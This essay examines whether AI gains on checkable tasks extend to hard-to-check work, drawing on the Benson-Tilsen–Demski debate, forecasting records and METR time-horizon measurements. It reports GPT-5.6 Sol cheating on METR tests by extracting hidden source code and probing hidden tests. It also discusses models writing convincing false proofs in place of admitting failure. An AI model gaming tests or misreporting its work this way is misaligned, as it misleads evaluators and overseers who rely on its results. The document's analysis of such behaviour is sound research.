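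The distinction depends on how a mind came to have an idea, so no one can tell from the finished idea which kind it is. A model may state a definition correctly because it worked the definition out or because the definition appeared thousands of times in its training data. Benson-Tilsen also has no measurements of how people form concepts. He draws on watching himself think, following other people's attempts to solve hard problems, and spending time with children. He calls his account a set of speculative hints. Demski worried that critics could keep redefining "creative" to mean whatever AI can't yet do.

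### Finished work and the work behind it

A model might still pick up the generators from human writing that showed them at work, but Benson-Tilsen argues that human writing mostly doesn't. Mathematicians publish proofs, but very few have written at length about how they think. He names George Pólya, Jacques Hadamard and Mikhail Gromov as exceptions. Papers leave out the failed ideas, the false starts and the many combinations that a researcher dropped after a moment, so the reader doesn't see how the researcher reached the result.

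Researchers couldn't supply the missing part by writing more text. People can't observe most of their own thinking, any more than they can feel how long a nerve cell takes to reabsorb a chemical signal. Text contains only indirect traces of this thinking, and he doubts that training on them would recover it.

Steve Newman made a similar argument in *Process vs. Product*, a 2023 essay written when GPT-4 powered the most advanced version of ChatGPT. Models are trained on finished books and working code, he wrote, but not on the editing and debugging that went into them. He contrasted this with school, where children learn long multiplication by practising a procedure, not by seeing thousands of correct answers. GPT-4 failed all ten times he asked it to multiply 3,523 by 5,573, although he acknowledged that the way models split numbers into pieces put it at a disadvantage.

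Newman also described how an author writing a textbook may add a sentence, notice that it depends on a concept planned for a later chapter, revise the outline, look something up and go back to change an earlier example. The published book shows none of these steps. He thought it would not be enough for a model to list the steps in advance and carry them out one by one, because the need for a step often becomes clear only during the work.

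Newman considered two ways to supply the missing experience. One was to record people at work. Google had trained a programming tool on the sequence of edits its engineers made, and the tool wrote programs in stages, starting with a simple working skeleton. But the recordings couldn't show what an engineer was thinking during a five-minute pause. The other was reinforcement learning, which Google had used to train AlphaGo to beat the best players of the board game Go. Newman saw that reinforcement learning would be harder to apply to other work. A company could have a model write a million novels, but it would still need a way to tell which were good.

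Developers have since taken the second route wherever they could score the results. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, learned from its own attempts, including failed ones, as well as from finished human work. This weakens Newman's argument in mathematics and programming, but he was partly right, because the gains required separate training with its own tasks and scores.

Benson-Tilsen made his argument after such training had become common, and his point about feedback still applies to it. Most of the attempts are short compared with the years a scientist may spend on one problem. Demski replied that learning to succeed at short attempts might teach a model more than this suggests. He imagined a model that keeps getting better at proving theorems. Once it had learned the usual tactics, it would have to invent new abstractions while reasoning, because the remaining theorems would require them.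 Reinforcement learning would then reward inventing concepts, even though nobody had recorded how people do it.

Demski identified the likely crux as whether near-term models and their training data can supply the important parts of thinking. A crux is a point on which changing one's mind would change the rest of one's view. Nie and colleagues' experiment gives Benson-Tilsen some support, because training mostly made a small model more likely to find solutions it could already find. But the questions were school mathematics, which seldom requires inventing a concept, so the experiment barely tests Demski's crux.

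### The missing update

People often judge understanding by conversation. If someone talks sensibly about category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, a listener can usually infer that they can probably also recognise the same structures in a new setting, change a definition and sense what would follow. Benson-Tilsen argues that this inference fails for language models. Developers have optimised them for tasks that are short, clearly scorable and rich in examples, and answering fluently about category theory is such a task. The abilities that would reveal generators take a long time to show, are hard to score and leave few examples to train on. He therefore accepts much of the training-signal view's account of where models do well, but takes it as a reason to trust their successes less.

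He calls the result a "missing update". People saw language models do impressive things and concluded, rightly in his opinion, that someone had built a surprisingly general system. He thinks they should also have concluded that those things require less general intelligence than everyone had thought, but most people didn't.

A calculation with invented numbers, which serve only as an illustration, shows how much the second conclusion matters. Suppose an observer starts with odds of 1 to 4 that a system has real generators, which is a probability of 20%. The system then discusses category theory fluently. The observer believes that a system with generators would do this with a probability of 0.9 and a system without them with a probability of 0.05. The behaviour is therefore 0.9 ÷ 0.05, or 18, times as likely if the system has generators. By Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies the starting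 odds by this likelihood ratio:

1/4 × 18 = 4.5

Odds of 4.5 to 1 are a probability of 82%.

The observer then learns how many textbooks, lecture notes and forum answers were in the training data, and now puts the probability that a system without generators would talk fluently at 0.7. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.9 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.29. The odds that the system has generators become about 0.32 to 1, or a probability of 24%, which is only slightly above the 20% the observer started with.

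| Chance of the behaviour without generators | Likelihood ratio | Probability of generators afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 18 | 82% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 43% |
| 0.7 | 1.29 | 24% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 20% |

Models do many impressive things, but these feats probably aren't independent evidence. One fact, such as a huge amount of relevant training data, could make them all likely, in which case ten feats would count for little more than one. If they were independent, ten feats with a likelihood ratio of 1.29 each would raise the probability from 20% to about 76%. Benson-Tilsen made a related point with a drawing in which the range of things models can do keeps growing inside the range of human knowledge. He argued that this growth doesn't keep adding evidence of general intelligence, though he admitted that his reasoning was unclear and might be badly flawed.

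Demski accepted part of the missing update. In 2016 he thought deep learning, the use of large neural networks, had about an even chance of being the right approach to AGI. He had also expected machines that could converse this well to understand much more than they turned out to. He saw two possible explanations. Conversation may need less understanding than he had thought, as Benson-Tilsen says, or the other abilities may be arriving later, just as the first aeroplanes lacked most of what later ones could do. He concluded from recent years that AI advances more often through many small steps than through rare, deep insights.

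The argument about the missing update is easy to misuse, because a sceptic can decide after any success that the task never required intelligence, and then no achievement will count. A reader of *Process vs. Product* remembered this happening in computer chess. As programs improved, experts attributed their clever moves first to luck, then to calculation and then to patterns that programmers had supplied. Many said that the programs would never have new ideas. Stronger programs then found attacks and defences that people had ruled out, and changed how experts play. The sceptics were right that chess doesn't require general intelligence, but wrong to conclude that the programs would produce nothing original.

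Every chess game can be scored perfectly, so the example is weaker evidence about work that nobody can score. But it does show that an observer needs some reason beyond the machine's success at the task to raise the figure from 0.05 to 0.7. Large amounts of similar training text would be such a reason, and so would the machine's failure on a slightly altered question that anyone with real understanding could answer.

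### "Connect the dots" and BabyLM

Demski offered two pieces of research as evidence that models are less limited than Benson-Tilsen believes. The first was a paper by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues that Demski and Benson-Tilsen call "connect the dots". As Demski described it, the researchers trained a language model on the inputs and outputs of a Python function without showing it the code, and the model could sometimes write the code itself.

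Suppose a model is trained on examples in which f turns 1 into 5, 2 into 8 and 10 into 32. If the model then writes that f multiplies a number by three and adds two, it has inferred the rule, because none of the examples include it. Demski concluded that models can learn new concepts by induction to some extent, and expected this ability to grow as models become larger.

Benson-Tilsen replied that the result, as he understood it, concerns the less important half of concept learning. He said the model already had the mental parts it needed and learned from a few examples which of them the name "f" refers to. In the example above, it would already know multiplication and addition. A child does the same thing when learning the word "chair" after building the concept, and Benson-Tilsen is interested in how the child came to have the concept.

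Demski thought this reply unfairly changed the standard, because people also build new concepts from older ones, and a critic can always call the older ones the important part. Benson-Tilsen suggested that Demski had skimmed the paper and believed too much of it. Demski said he had talked to one of its authors instead of reading it. By the end of the exchange, he suspected that he and Benson-Tilsen disagreed more about the word "creative" than about the paper.

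As Demski describes the result, the model formed a belief that no single example stated, which is more than copying. But Python code expresses a function through operations the model had already encountered, so the experiment can't show whether the model could have invented an operation it lacked.

The second piece of research was the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train language models on roughly as much language as a person learns from. Demski said they had matched GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by adjusting the model's design and repeating the same text more often. He had once thought that models would always need far more data than people, because they had to memorise many cases where a person would grasp a single rule. He gave up that view because it implied that such a result was impossible.

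Benson-Tilsen asked what this was supposed to prove, since GPT-2 is much worse than current models. Demski answered that the researchers had small budgets, so GPT-2's level was about what one would expect. He found it plausible that a large company could reach GPT-4's level with the same amount of text, and thought companies hadn't tried because adding data had been easier. When a commenter made a similar argument, Benson-Tilsen asked whether it treated a hypothetical result as evidence.

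He said he would be surprised if a model trained on ten times as many books as a well-read person reads by age forty could match the leading models of 2025. A person who read a 100,000-word book every week for forty years would read about 208 million words, so the model would be trained on about 2.1 billion. Newman put GPT-4's training data at trillions of words, and one trillion is about 480 times that amount.

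BabyLM therefore counts against the strong claim that this type of model can't learn language from a human amount of text, but it doesn't show that such a model could learn most of what GPT-4 knows from so little. Despite its length, the exchange isn't central to Benson-Tilsen's argument, because he called data efficiency a side issue for him. He would shorten his forecast much more if models began to produce interesting concepts originarily.

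### The weaknesses both men accepted

Demski agreed with Benson-Tilsen that the models of 2025 had three weaknesses. They did poorly on novel and creative tasks, needed far more data than people do to learn the same thing, and couldn't do many things that a person with the same knowledge could have done. Demski thought that larger models or better training might remove all three weaknesses, while Benson-Tilsen saw them as signs that generators were missing.

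The evidence for poor performance on novel tasks is the most outdated. Demski's examples came from mathematics. He reported that models explained textbook category theory well but made basic mistakes on questions that weren't quite like those in a textbook. When he asked for a proof of a new theorem, he usually got a convincing argument that assumed what it was supposed to prove, without making this obvious. He hadn't yet tried the category theory questions on the newer models that reason at length before answering. By 2026 AI systems were solving hard problems in mathematics, so the weakness can't be as broad as these examples suggest.

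AI systems may still have a narrower weakness. In Redwood Research's informal trials, AI struggled to find and choose ideas for a research problem that people had already optimised well. This fits Benson-Tilsen's view, but people also make slow progress on a problem once others have found the easy improvements.

Companies still rely on large amounts of data to train their models. Models practise on hundreds of copied websites, whereas a person who has learned to order food on one site can usually manage on the next. In Newman's comparison from Go, AlphaGo had studied tens of millions of games by the time it reached the level of a human champion, while a person who played ten games a day for twenty years would play only 73,000. However, these cases show only how much data developers chose to use, which may be more than the models needed. A company will buy more data if that is cheaper than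 a more efficient method.

In some kinds of work, what models can do still falls far short of what they know. Current models can discuss architecture, animation and data analysis in great detail. A professional with that knowledge would presumably complete most of the projects in the Remote Labor Index to a client's satisfaction, but Claude Fable 5 did so for fewer than one in five. Earlier systems did much worse, so the gap is shrinking. Some failures may also come from trouble with files, images or specialised software, which would be weak evidence about whether models understand concepts. In some other work, models compare favourably with professionals. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree much faster than Epoch AI believes an engineer could.

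One commenter on the dialogue thought Benson-Tilsen had overlooked a better argument than any of these, which was that models were bad at getting things done. In 2025 they struggled to run a vending machine business or finish a Pokémon game. The commenter said time horizons of more than 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks would change his mind. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 falls within that range, but it is very uncertain and comes from benchmark tasks.

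Benson-Tilsen had declined to rely on that argument. He expected reinforcement learning to fix many such failures and said he wouldn't be surprised if AI soon managed vending machines or drove cars by itself. Success at long practical tasks therefore doesn't refute his view, and past failures weren't good evidence for it. He predicts instead that models won't, by themselves, produce many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians.

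## The view that hard-to-check work is improving too, only later

Demski expects AI systems to improve at hard-to-check work too, but later than at mathematics and programming. He was partly persuaded by *AI 2027*, a published scenario of very rapid AI progress, which argues that models don't have to improve steadily at everything. If they keep getting better at the skills that speed up AI research, such as programming, the abilities that lag behind can catch up afterwards.

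### How each training method raised the limit

In his dialogue with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Demski estimated that GPT-1 wrote roughly like a primary-school pupil in 2018, GPT-4 like an undergraduate in 2023 and Claude 3 Opus like a graduate student in 2024. He said it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around the human level. Benson-Tilsen pointed out that the models learn mostly from human-written text, so stopping there would make sense. Demski accepted that this defeated the argument as he had stated it.

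His second argument is about the upper limit of each training method. A model that only learns to predict text can at best match what people write in large quantities. Training on human preferences raises the limit to the best answers people can recognise, which are often better than those they could write. In practice the model falls short of that limit, because raters often work quickly and the reward model learns only part of their judgment. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks raises the limit again, to whatever someone can score, because a program can confirm that a solution works even if no person could have found it.

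OpenAI made the second method prominent with ChatGPT in November 2022 and the third with o1 in September 2024. Demski concluded that companies can switch methods when the old ones stop producing gains, and he expected them to do so again.

The highest of these limits still applies only to tasks that someone can score. Demski assumes that ways of reasoning that succeed on those tasks will help with others too. Benson-Tilsen asked whether Demski's disappointing conversations with models about category theory counted as a test. Demski said they did, because someone could make a benchmark out of them. If so, developers could bring many hard-to-check tasks within reach by building benchmarks for them. Benson-Tilsen doubts that a benchmark would capture the abilities he cares about, because they take too long to show.

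### Everything that follows from what people know

Demski used the idea of a "deductive closure" of human knowledge, which another participant had suggested in a live debate, to show how far such methods might go. This is every conclusion someone could reach by combining things people already know. Suppose one paper reports that a drug blocks an enzyme, and another that patients with some disease have too much of that enzyme. Together, the papers already imply that the drug might help those patients, even if nobody has read both. Demski thought a system that reached this limit would answer expert questions better than any human expert, even without the kind of creativity that Benson-Tilsen says is missing.

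The "inductive closure" also includes the general rules someone could infer from known cases, then everything that follows from those rules, then any patterns in the results, and so on.

A commenter objected that the deductive closure is far too large. The basic axioms of set theory alone imply many theorems that nobody has found. A simple program that tries all possible proofs would eventually reach any of these theorems, but it would take far too long to be useful. Demski agreed that he should have included only conclusions that can be reached with a realistic amount of computing.

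That correction weakens his argument. A million known results form about 500 billion pairs, and most pairs lead nowhere. A system with limited computing power needs judgment to guess well which ones are worth trying. The limit therefore depends on how good the system's judgment can become, which is a large part of what the two men disagree about.

Demski also doubted whether anything like the models of 2025 could get there. They reminded him of students who had memorised the textbook without doing the exercises. He suspected their training was partly to blame, because it rewards a model more for giving people what they ask for than for admitting it can't. A model that can't find a valid proof may then write a convincing false one. If he is right, developers could fix some of these failures by rewarding honesty, without a new theory of intelligence. He presented this as an intuition and had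 no experiment to support it.

### Fixing weaknesses one at a time

Mateusz Bagiński, who attended the live debate, compared Demski's approach to whack-a-mole. Benson-Tilsen would name a weakness of language models, Demski would suggest a remedy, and they would move on to the next weakness. Bagiński thought that after enough rounds Demski should expect more weaknesses that nobody had named yet, and that he would need to understand intelligence well enough to account for those too before he could be confident that superintelligence was near.

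People who worry about AI risk often make the same argument about safety measures. Demski replied that the argument is much stronger there, because the first problem researchers miss in a superintelligent system could kill everyone. Researchers who fail to make a system more capable can try again, so he called capability research "whack-a-mole with infinite retries". He also argued that people don't have to fix every weakness themselves, because a system that still had basic limitations might be good enough at AI research to help fix the rest.

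In the comments, Bagiński suggested that the weaknesses might share a source, which researchers were unlikely to remove by fixing the weaknesses one at a time. He accepted that they would succeed with unlimited time and resources, but Demski had put the probability of success by 2030 at 60%. Demski replied that each fix makes AI a better research assistant, and that people who study many individual weaknesses may discover their cause.

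The chance to retry is a good reason to expect that researchers will eventually succeed, but it gives little indication of when. The timing depends on how many major changes they still have to make, which neither man had a way to estimate. Demski counted roughly one major change every two years. At that pace, two more would take about four years and ten more about twenty. If AI assistance doubled the pace, ten changes would still take about a decade.

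### Automating ordinary research

Demski thinks AI could speed up its own development without being very creative. He says a professor's idea for an AI system may take several generations of graduate students thirty years to build. If models could write the software in a few weeks, researchers could try many neglected ideas and quickly learn which ones work. Models might also combine good methods now scattered across thousands of papers. People would still supply the new ideas, but they would have more time to think about them.

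Benson-Tilsen agreed that AI can speed up the relevant research, but doubted it would do so by much more than a factor of two. He also thought the large companies were mostly working on something else. "If you work on not-the-thing 3x faster, so what?" he asked. He compared Demski's forecast to watching carriages go from one horse to two, four and eight, and concluding that horses will soon pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become that much more powerful, but this required several new technologies.

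Demski answered that fields differ in how much they depend on rare insights. A programmer can often make an algorithm ten times faster by finding several small improvements, and an engineer might improve rocket engines several times in a career without being a genius. AI researchers also get quick feedback, because they can try an idea and see whether it works.

How much automation would speed up research depends partly on how researchers spend their time. Suppose they spend 80% of a project on building and testing, and AI makes that part ten times faster. The project then takes 20% + 8% = 28% of the original time, which is about 3.6 times as fast. If building and testing take up only 30% of the project, the project takes 73% of the original time, which is only about 1.4 times as fast. Even the larger speed-up would not satisfy Benson-Tilsen, who thinks most of these projects don't lead towards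 general intelligence at all.

Redwood Research's informal trials fit his side of the argument somewhat better, since AI helped much less with research ideas than with large software projects. Near the end of the dialogue, Demski also partly gave up the claim that creativity doesn't matter. He wrote that, depending on what "creative" means, AI may not bring a wave of innovation in AI research if current models have no creativity at all, though he believes they have a little.

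During the exchange, Demski lowered his probability of superintelligence by 2030 from 60% to 50% and then to about 30%. By superintelligence he meant AI that can do almost anything better than people. He reached the last figure after reasoning that AI assistants capable of major innovations would have to come first, either through one or two more major changes in training or through larger training runs before the money ran out around 2028. He gave superintelligence by 2030 at most a 10% chance if the only change was a 568-fold increase in computing for the largest training runs.

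Benson-Tilsen gave the companies' current work less than a 4% chance of leading to AGI by 2030. In the comments, he put his overall probability at around 0.5% to 1%. He considered even a 0.1% risk of killing everyone far too high, and both men want AGI research to stop.

These forecasts are about something much bigger than hard-to-check work. Models could become good at planning, writing and choosing experiments over the next ten years without superintelligence arriving by 2030, so someone can accept that progress on hard-to-check work is only delayed and still think 30% is too high.

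### How pass-or-fail grading hides progress

A researcher who asks a model to propose an experiment usually wants to know whether the proposal is good enough to run. If each new model's proposals are better than the last model's but still need major changes, the researcher rejects them all, and the models seem not to have improved. Once the proposals become good enough, the ability seems to appear suddenly.

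The effect is especially strong when a piece of work has many parts and all of them must be right. Suppose a task has 14 requirements and a model meets each with probability q, independently of the others. On average it meets 14q of them, but it meets all 14 with probability q^14:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average number met | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.0 | 0.006% |
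| 70% | 9.8 | 0.7% |
| 80% | 11.2 | 4% |
| 90% | 12.6 | 23% |
| 95% | 13.3 | 49% |
| 99% | 13.9 | 87% |

As q rises from 50% to 80%, the model meets four more requirements on average but still almost never completes the task. As q rises from 90% to 99%, it meets only about one more, but its success rate rises from 23% to 87%.

Demski made a similar point about what he calls "conceptual resolution", meaning how much complexity a model can handle at once. In 2025, image generators could draw one or a few people well but still produced misshapen hands and limbs in crowds. Someone who asked only for crowds would have missed the improvement in simpler pictures.

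In August 2026, a researcher at MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, looked for hidden progress of this kind by asking 12 models, released over about three years, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety. Each model made three attempts. The researcher wrote 14 requirements for a correct program and counted how many each attempt met.

In the original experiment, two players debate which handwritten digit an image shows. One argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They take turns revealing single pixels until a judge has seen six, and the judge then decides who wins. The judge is a small neural network trained to recognise digits from only six pixels. The players choose pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations of a game and favours the promising ones, so they need no training. A correct program therefore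 has to train the judge and run the game.

GPT-3 started on the digit classifier but soon got lost. GPT-3.5 defined the classifier correctly but made conceptual mistakes, such as failing to train it on six pixels or letting the players choose at random. GPT-4 got neither half right. GPT-4 Turbo left placeholders instead of code for the hardest parts, and GPT-4o either did the same or got the tree search wrong. One of o1's three attempts contained a real tree search and a working debate. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote programs that looked mostly correct but had subtle errors. In one case, a missing minus sign on the lying player's turns made the two players cooperate instead of compete.

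GPT-5 was the first model to reproduce the experiment regularly. Most attempts by GPT-5 and its successors largely succeeded, including all three by GPT-5.6. Under pass-or-fail grading, almost every attempt by earlier models failed, but the number of requirements they met had been rising since GPT-3.5, nearly three years before GPT-5.

The researcher also concluded that some tasks may seem impossible to check only because current attempts are too poor to compare. In 2023 the attempts at this task were so bad that a checker could hardly have told better ones from worse, so the task would have looked unsuitable for reinforcement learning. Once models wrote partly correct programs, the same 14 requirements became useful for comparing them.

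This is good evidence that a pass-or-fail standard can hide years of progress on one task, but much weaker evidence about hard-to-check work. The experiment had been public since 2018, so later models may have seen the paper, discussions of it or similar code in their training data. The researcher could list the requirements for a correct answer in advance, which nobody can do for a research idea whose value will become clear only in several years. The task was also mostly programming, and developers were training models heavily on programming over the same period. With three attempts per model, small differences between neighbouring models may be due to chance.

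A partial score can also overstate how well a program works. A program that meets 13 of 14 requirements may be worthless if the missing one is the minus sign that makes the players compete. A long series of failures is consistent with no progress at all, so anyone who claims hidden progress needs a finer measure to show it. For freelance work, the rise in Remote Labor Index scores is more direct evidence of progress, because people judged the results.

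### Forecasts that proved too low

Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament, participants forecast AI scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, academic knowledge and reading. Models scored much higher than participants expected, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, underestimated progress even more than the experts did.

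The same happened with hard programming problems. In late 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems. The four best earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems in total, while GPT-5.2 solved five. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so the jump looks more dramatic than it was.

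A forecaster at METR described a similar mistake in Planned Obsolescence (2026), a blog about the future of AI. In January 2026 the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours, and the forecaster's median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. In February, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours. The model solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, though only four of them reliably. Reaching 24 hours would take only one more doubling in ten months, so the forecaster raised the guess to more than 100 hours. METR's estimate was rough, however, partly because the figures for how long the longest tasks take humans were often guesses.

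Forecasters aren't always too low. In a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, 421 people predicted where several measures would stand at the end of 2025:

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems, where 1 is the level of human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
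| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These people expected faster progress than most. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their forecasts were about right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one.

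Almost all of these forecasts concern checkable tasks, because survey organisers need a result that everyone will accept by a fixed date, and a benchmark score provides one. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks are "clean" and give good feedback, unlike real AI research, where many things happen at once in millions of lines of code. Forecasters who underestimated such scores may have been wrong only about how well training on checkable tasks works. The panel's newer forecasts have the same limitation. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 is that a model will complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success, up from 1.5 hours.

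Revenue is a partial exception, because customers pay for useful work whether or not a program can score it. The survey gave forecasters an out-of-date starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that the twofold to threefold growth they usually assumed would have been too low even from the correct figure. Total revenue doesn't show what customers paid for, though, and much of the growth could have come from programming.

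The METR forecaster still separates the two kinds of work. In the same Planned Obsolescence post, the forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI will take over all AI research, including choosing the ideas, by the end of 2026. That would require surprising progress in "research judgment" and "creativity", where AI systems still appeared worse than human researchers.

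## Is the obstacle the length of a task or the difficulty of checking it?

The METR forecaster's guesses, like many published forecasts of AI progress, extrapolate from time horizons, which rank tasks by how long they take people. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR reported that AI agents seemed to have the skills for most single steps but to struggle with long sequences of them, which gave it a reason to think that length itself matters. If so, a model that can handle longer and longer software tasks should also manage longer work of other kinds. If models instead fail on long work because it is hard to check, their horizons on automatically scored tasks could keep rising while their performance on other work lags far behind.

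### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's tasks range from completing a single word of code to training a small language model to act as a chatbot. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or computer security, and a program can score all of them.

To measure how long its tasks take, METR pays people to complete them. These people have about five years' experience on average, get the same instructions as the AI, and work as quickly as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the length of most tasks is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. They start out knowing nothing about the project, like a new hire or a freelancer, so someone who works with the same code every day would probably finish sooner.

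The model makes six attempts at each task. METR then fits a logistic curve, which predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length, as described in Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. On a logarithmic scale, going from one hour to two counts as much as going from eight to sixteen. One way to write the curve is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (T ÷ h)^b)

T is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When T equals h, the chance of success is 50%, whatever the value of b. The 80% horizon is the length at which (T ÷ h)^b equals one quarter. That is a quarter of the 50% horizon if b is 1, and a sixteenth if b is 0.5.

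### Recent figures and their limits

METR has few tasks long enough to test current models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take that long, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. The trend in time horizons depends somewhat on which tasks are in the suite.

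Cheating makes the measurements still less certain. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had run with the same kind of scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts:

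| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three values a robust measurement. The cheating also shows that an automatic test isn't always reliable.

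On 20 November 2026, METR updated its task suite to include much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, horizons grow about tenfold in a year. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) originally estimated a doubling every seven months for 2019 to 2025, which is a little over threefold growth per year.

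The models did much worse on tasks that required judgment. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument presumably takes a person much less than a week, so length probably doesn't explain that failure. Designing an evaluation can take a long time and requires new ideas, so the poor designs could have several causes.

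### Does every extra minute carry the same risk?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple way in which length alone could make tasks harder. Suppose an agent has the same small chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human time. If it has a 50% chance of getting through h minutes, it has a 25% chance of getting through twice as many. In general:

chance of success = 0.5^(T ÷ h)

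Ord's formula has no equivalent of b, so the 50% horizon determines the whole curve. The chance of success is 80% when T ÷ h equals log 0.8 ÷ log 0.5, or about 0.32. The 80% horizon should therefore always be about a third of the 50% horizon.

Claude Opus 4.5 is a useful test. On METR's original suite it had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, or roughly the 4 hours and 50 minutes mentioned in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27. A logistic curve passes through both of METR's figures if b is about 0.58. The two curves predict very different results for tasks of other lengths:

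| Length of task | Success if the failure rate is constant | Success on the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| About 10 hours | 25% | 40% |
| About 19 hours | 6% | 31% |

Claude was less reliable on short tasks than the formula predicts, and may have been more reliable on long ones. But METR had so few long tasks that the last two rows are mostly extrapolation.

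The most likely explanation is that tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose, for illustration, that Claude has a horizon of 18 hours on 60% of tasks and 29 minutes on the other 40%, and that its failure rate is constant within each group. It would then succeed on 80% of 27-minute tasks and 50% of 289-minute tasks, as METR found. Many other mixtures would fit equally well.

METR's results for GPT-5 show that tasks of similar length can differ widely in how hard they are for a model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt for about a third, failed on every attempt for about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, a model with a 50% chance on each attempt would pass all six attempts on only 1.6% of tasks and fail all six on another 1.6%. Ord's formula puts each share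 below 7% even for the shortest and longest tasks in this range. A 50% horizon therefore mostly reflects a mixture of tasks that suit the model and tasks that don't, as Redwood Research also notes.

The failure rate may also fall as a task goes on. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, an essay by a contributor to METR's research, reports that researchers find this pattern when they fit the rate to agents' results. An agent may become less likely to fail once it understands a project. But differences in difficulty between tasks would produce the same pattern, because early failures are mostly on the harder tasks, which leaves a larger share of attempts on easier ones. In the illustration above, the average failure rate falls from about 1% per minute at the start to less than 0.1% after three hours, although each group's rate stays constant.

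On tasks from OpenAI's own researchers, agents' success rates also fall more slowly with task length than Ord's formula predicts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The formula assumes a constant failure rate, so doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, and 46% should fall to about 21%. In March the figures were 23% and 13%, but the formula predicts 5% for the longer tasks. Researchers may mostly give agents the long tasks that look manageable, which could explain part of the difference.

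The formula isn't always so far off. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports an 80% horizon of about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The formula would predict about 5 hours from a 50% horizon of 16 hours, though the model's actual 50% horizon could be longer.

These results show that the time a task takes a human doesn't alone determine a model's chance of success, but they don't identify what makes one two-hour task harder than another. In METR's original suite, the difference can't be whether a program can score the task, because a program scores them all. Possible explanations are that the model can test its own work on only some tasks, or that some tasks require rare expertise or a new idea. Random mistakes could still explain many of the failures on any particular task.

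### Months of work that a program can check

Models can complete some software projects that take people months, which suggests that length isn't the main obstacle. Some software tasks are easy and cheap to check and don't need new ideas. Ryan Greenblatt had expected the 50% horizon on such tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's suite. In spring 2026, he estimated that it was around 20 times as long and thought that well over 100 times was plausible.

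Multiplying METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 by 20 gives 240 hours, or six working weeks. Multiplying it by 100 gives 30 weeks. Both fall within Greenblatt's range of one month to several years, which refers to success on half of such tasks. He expected the horizon for 90% success to be closer to hours or days than to months, even by the end of 2026.

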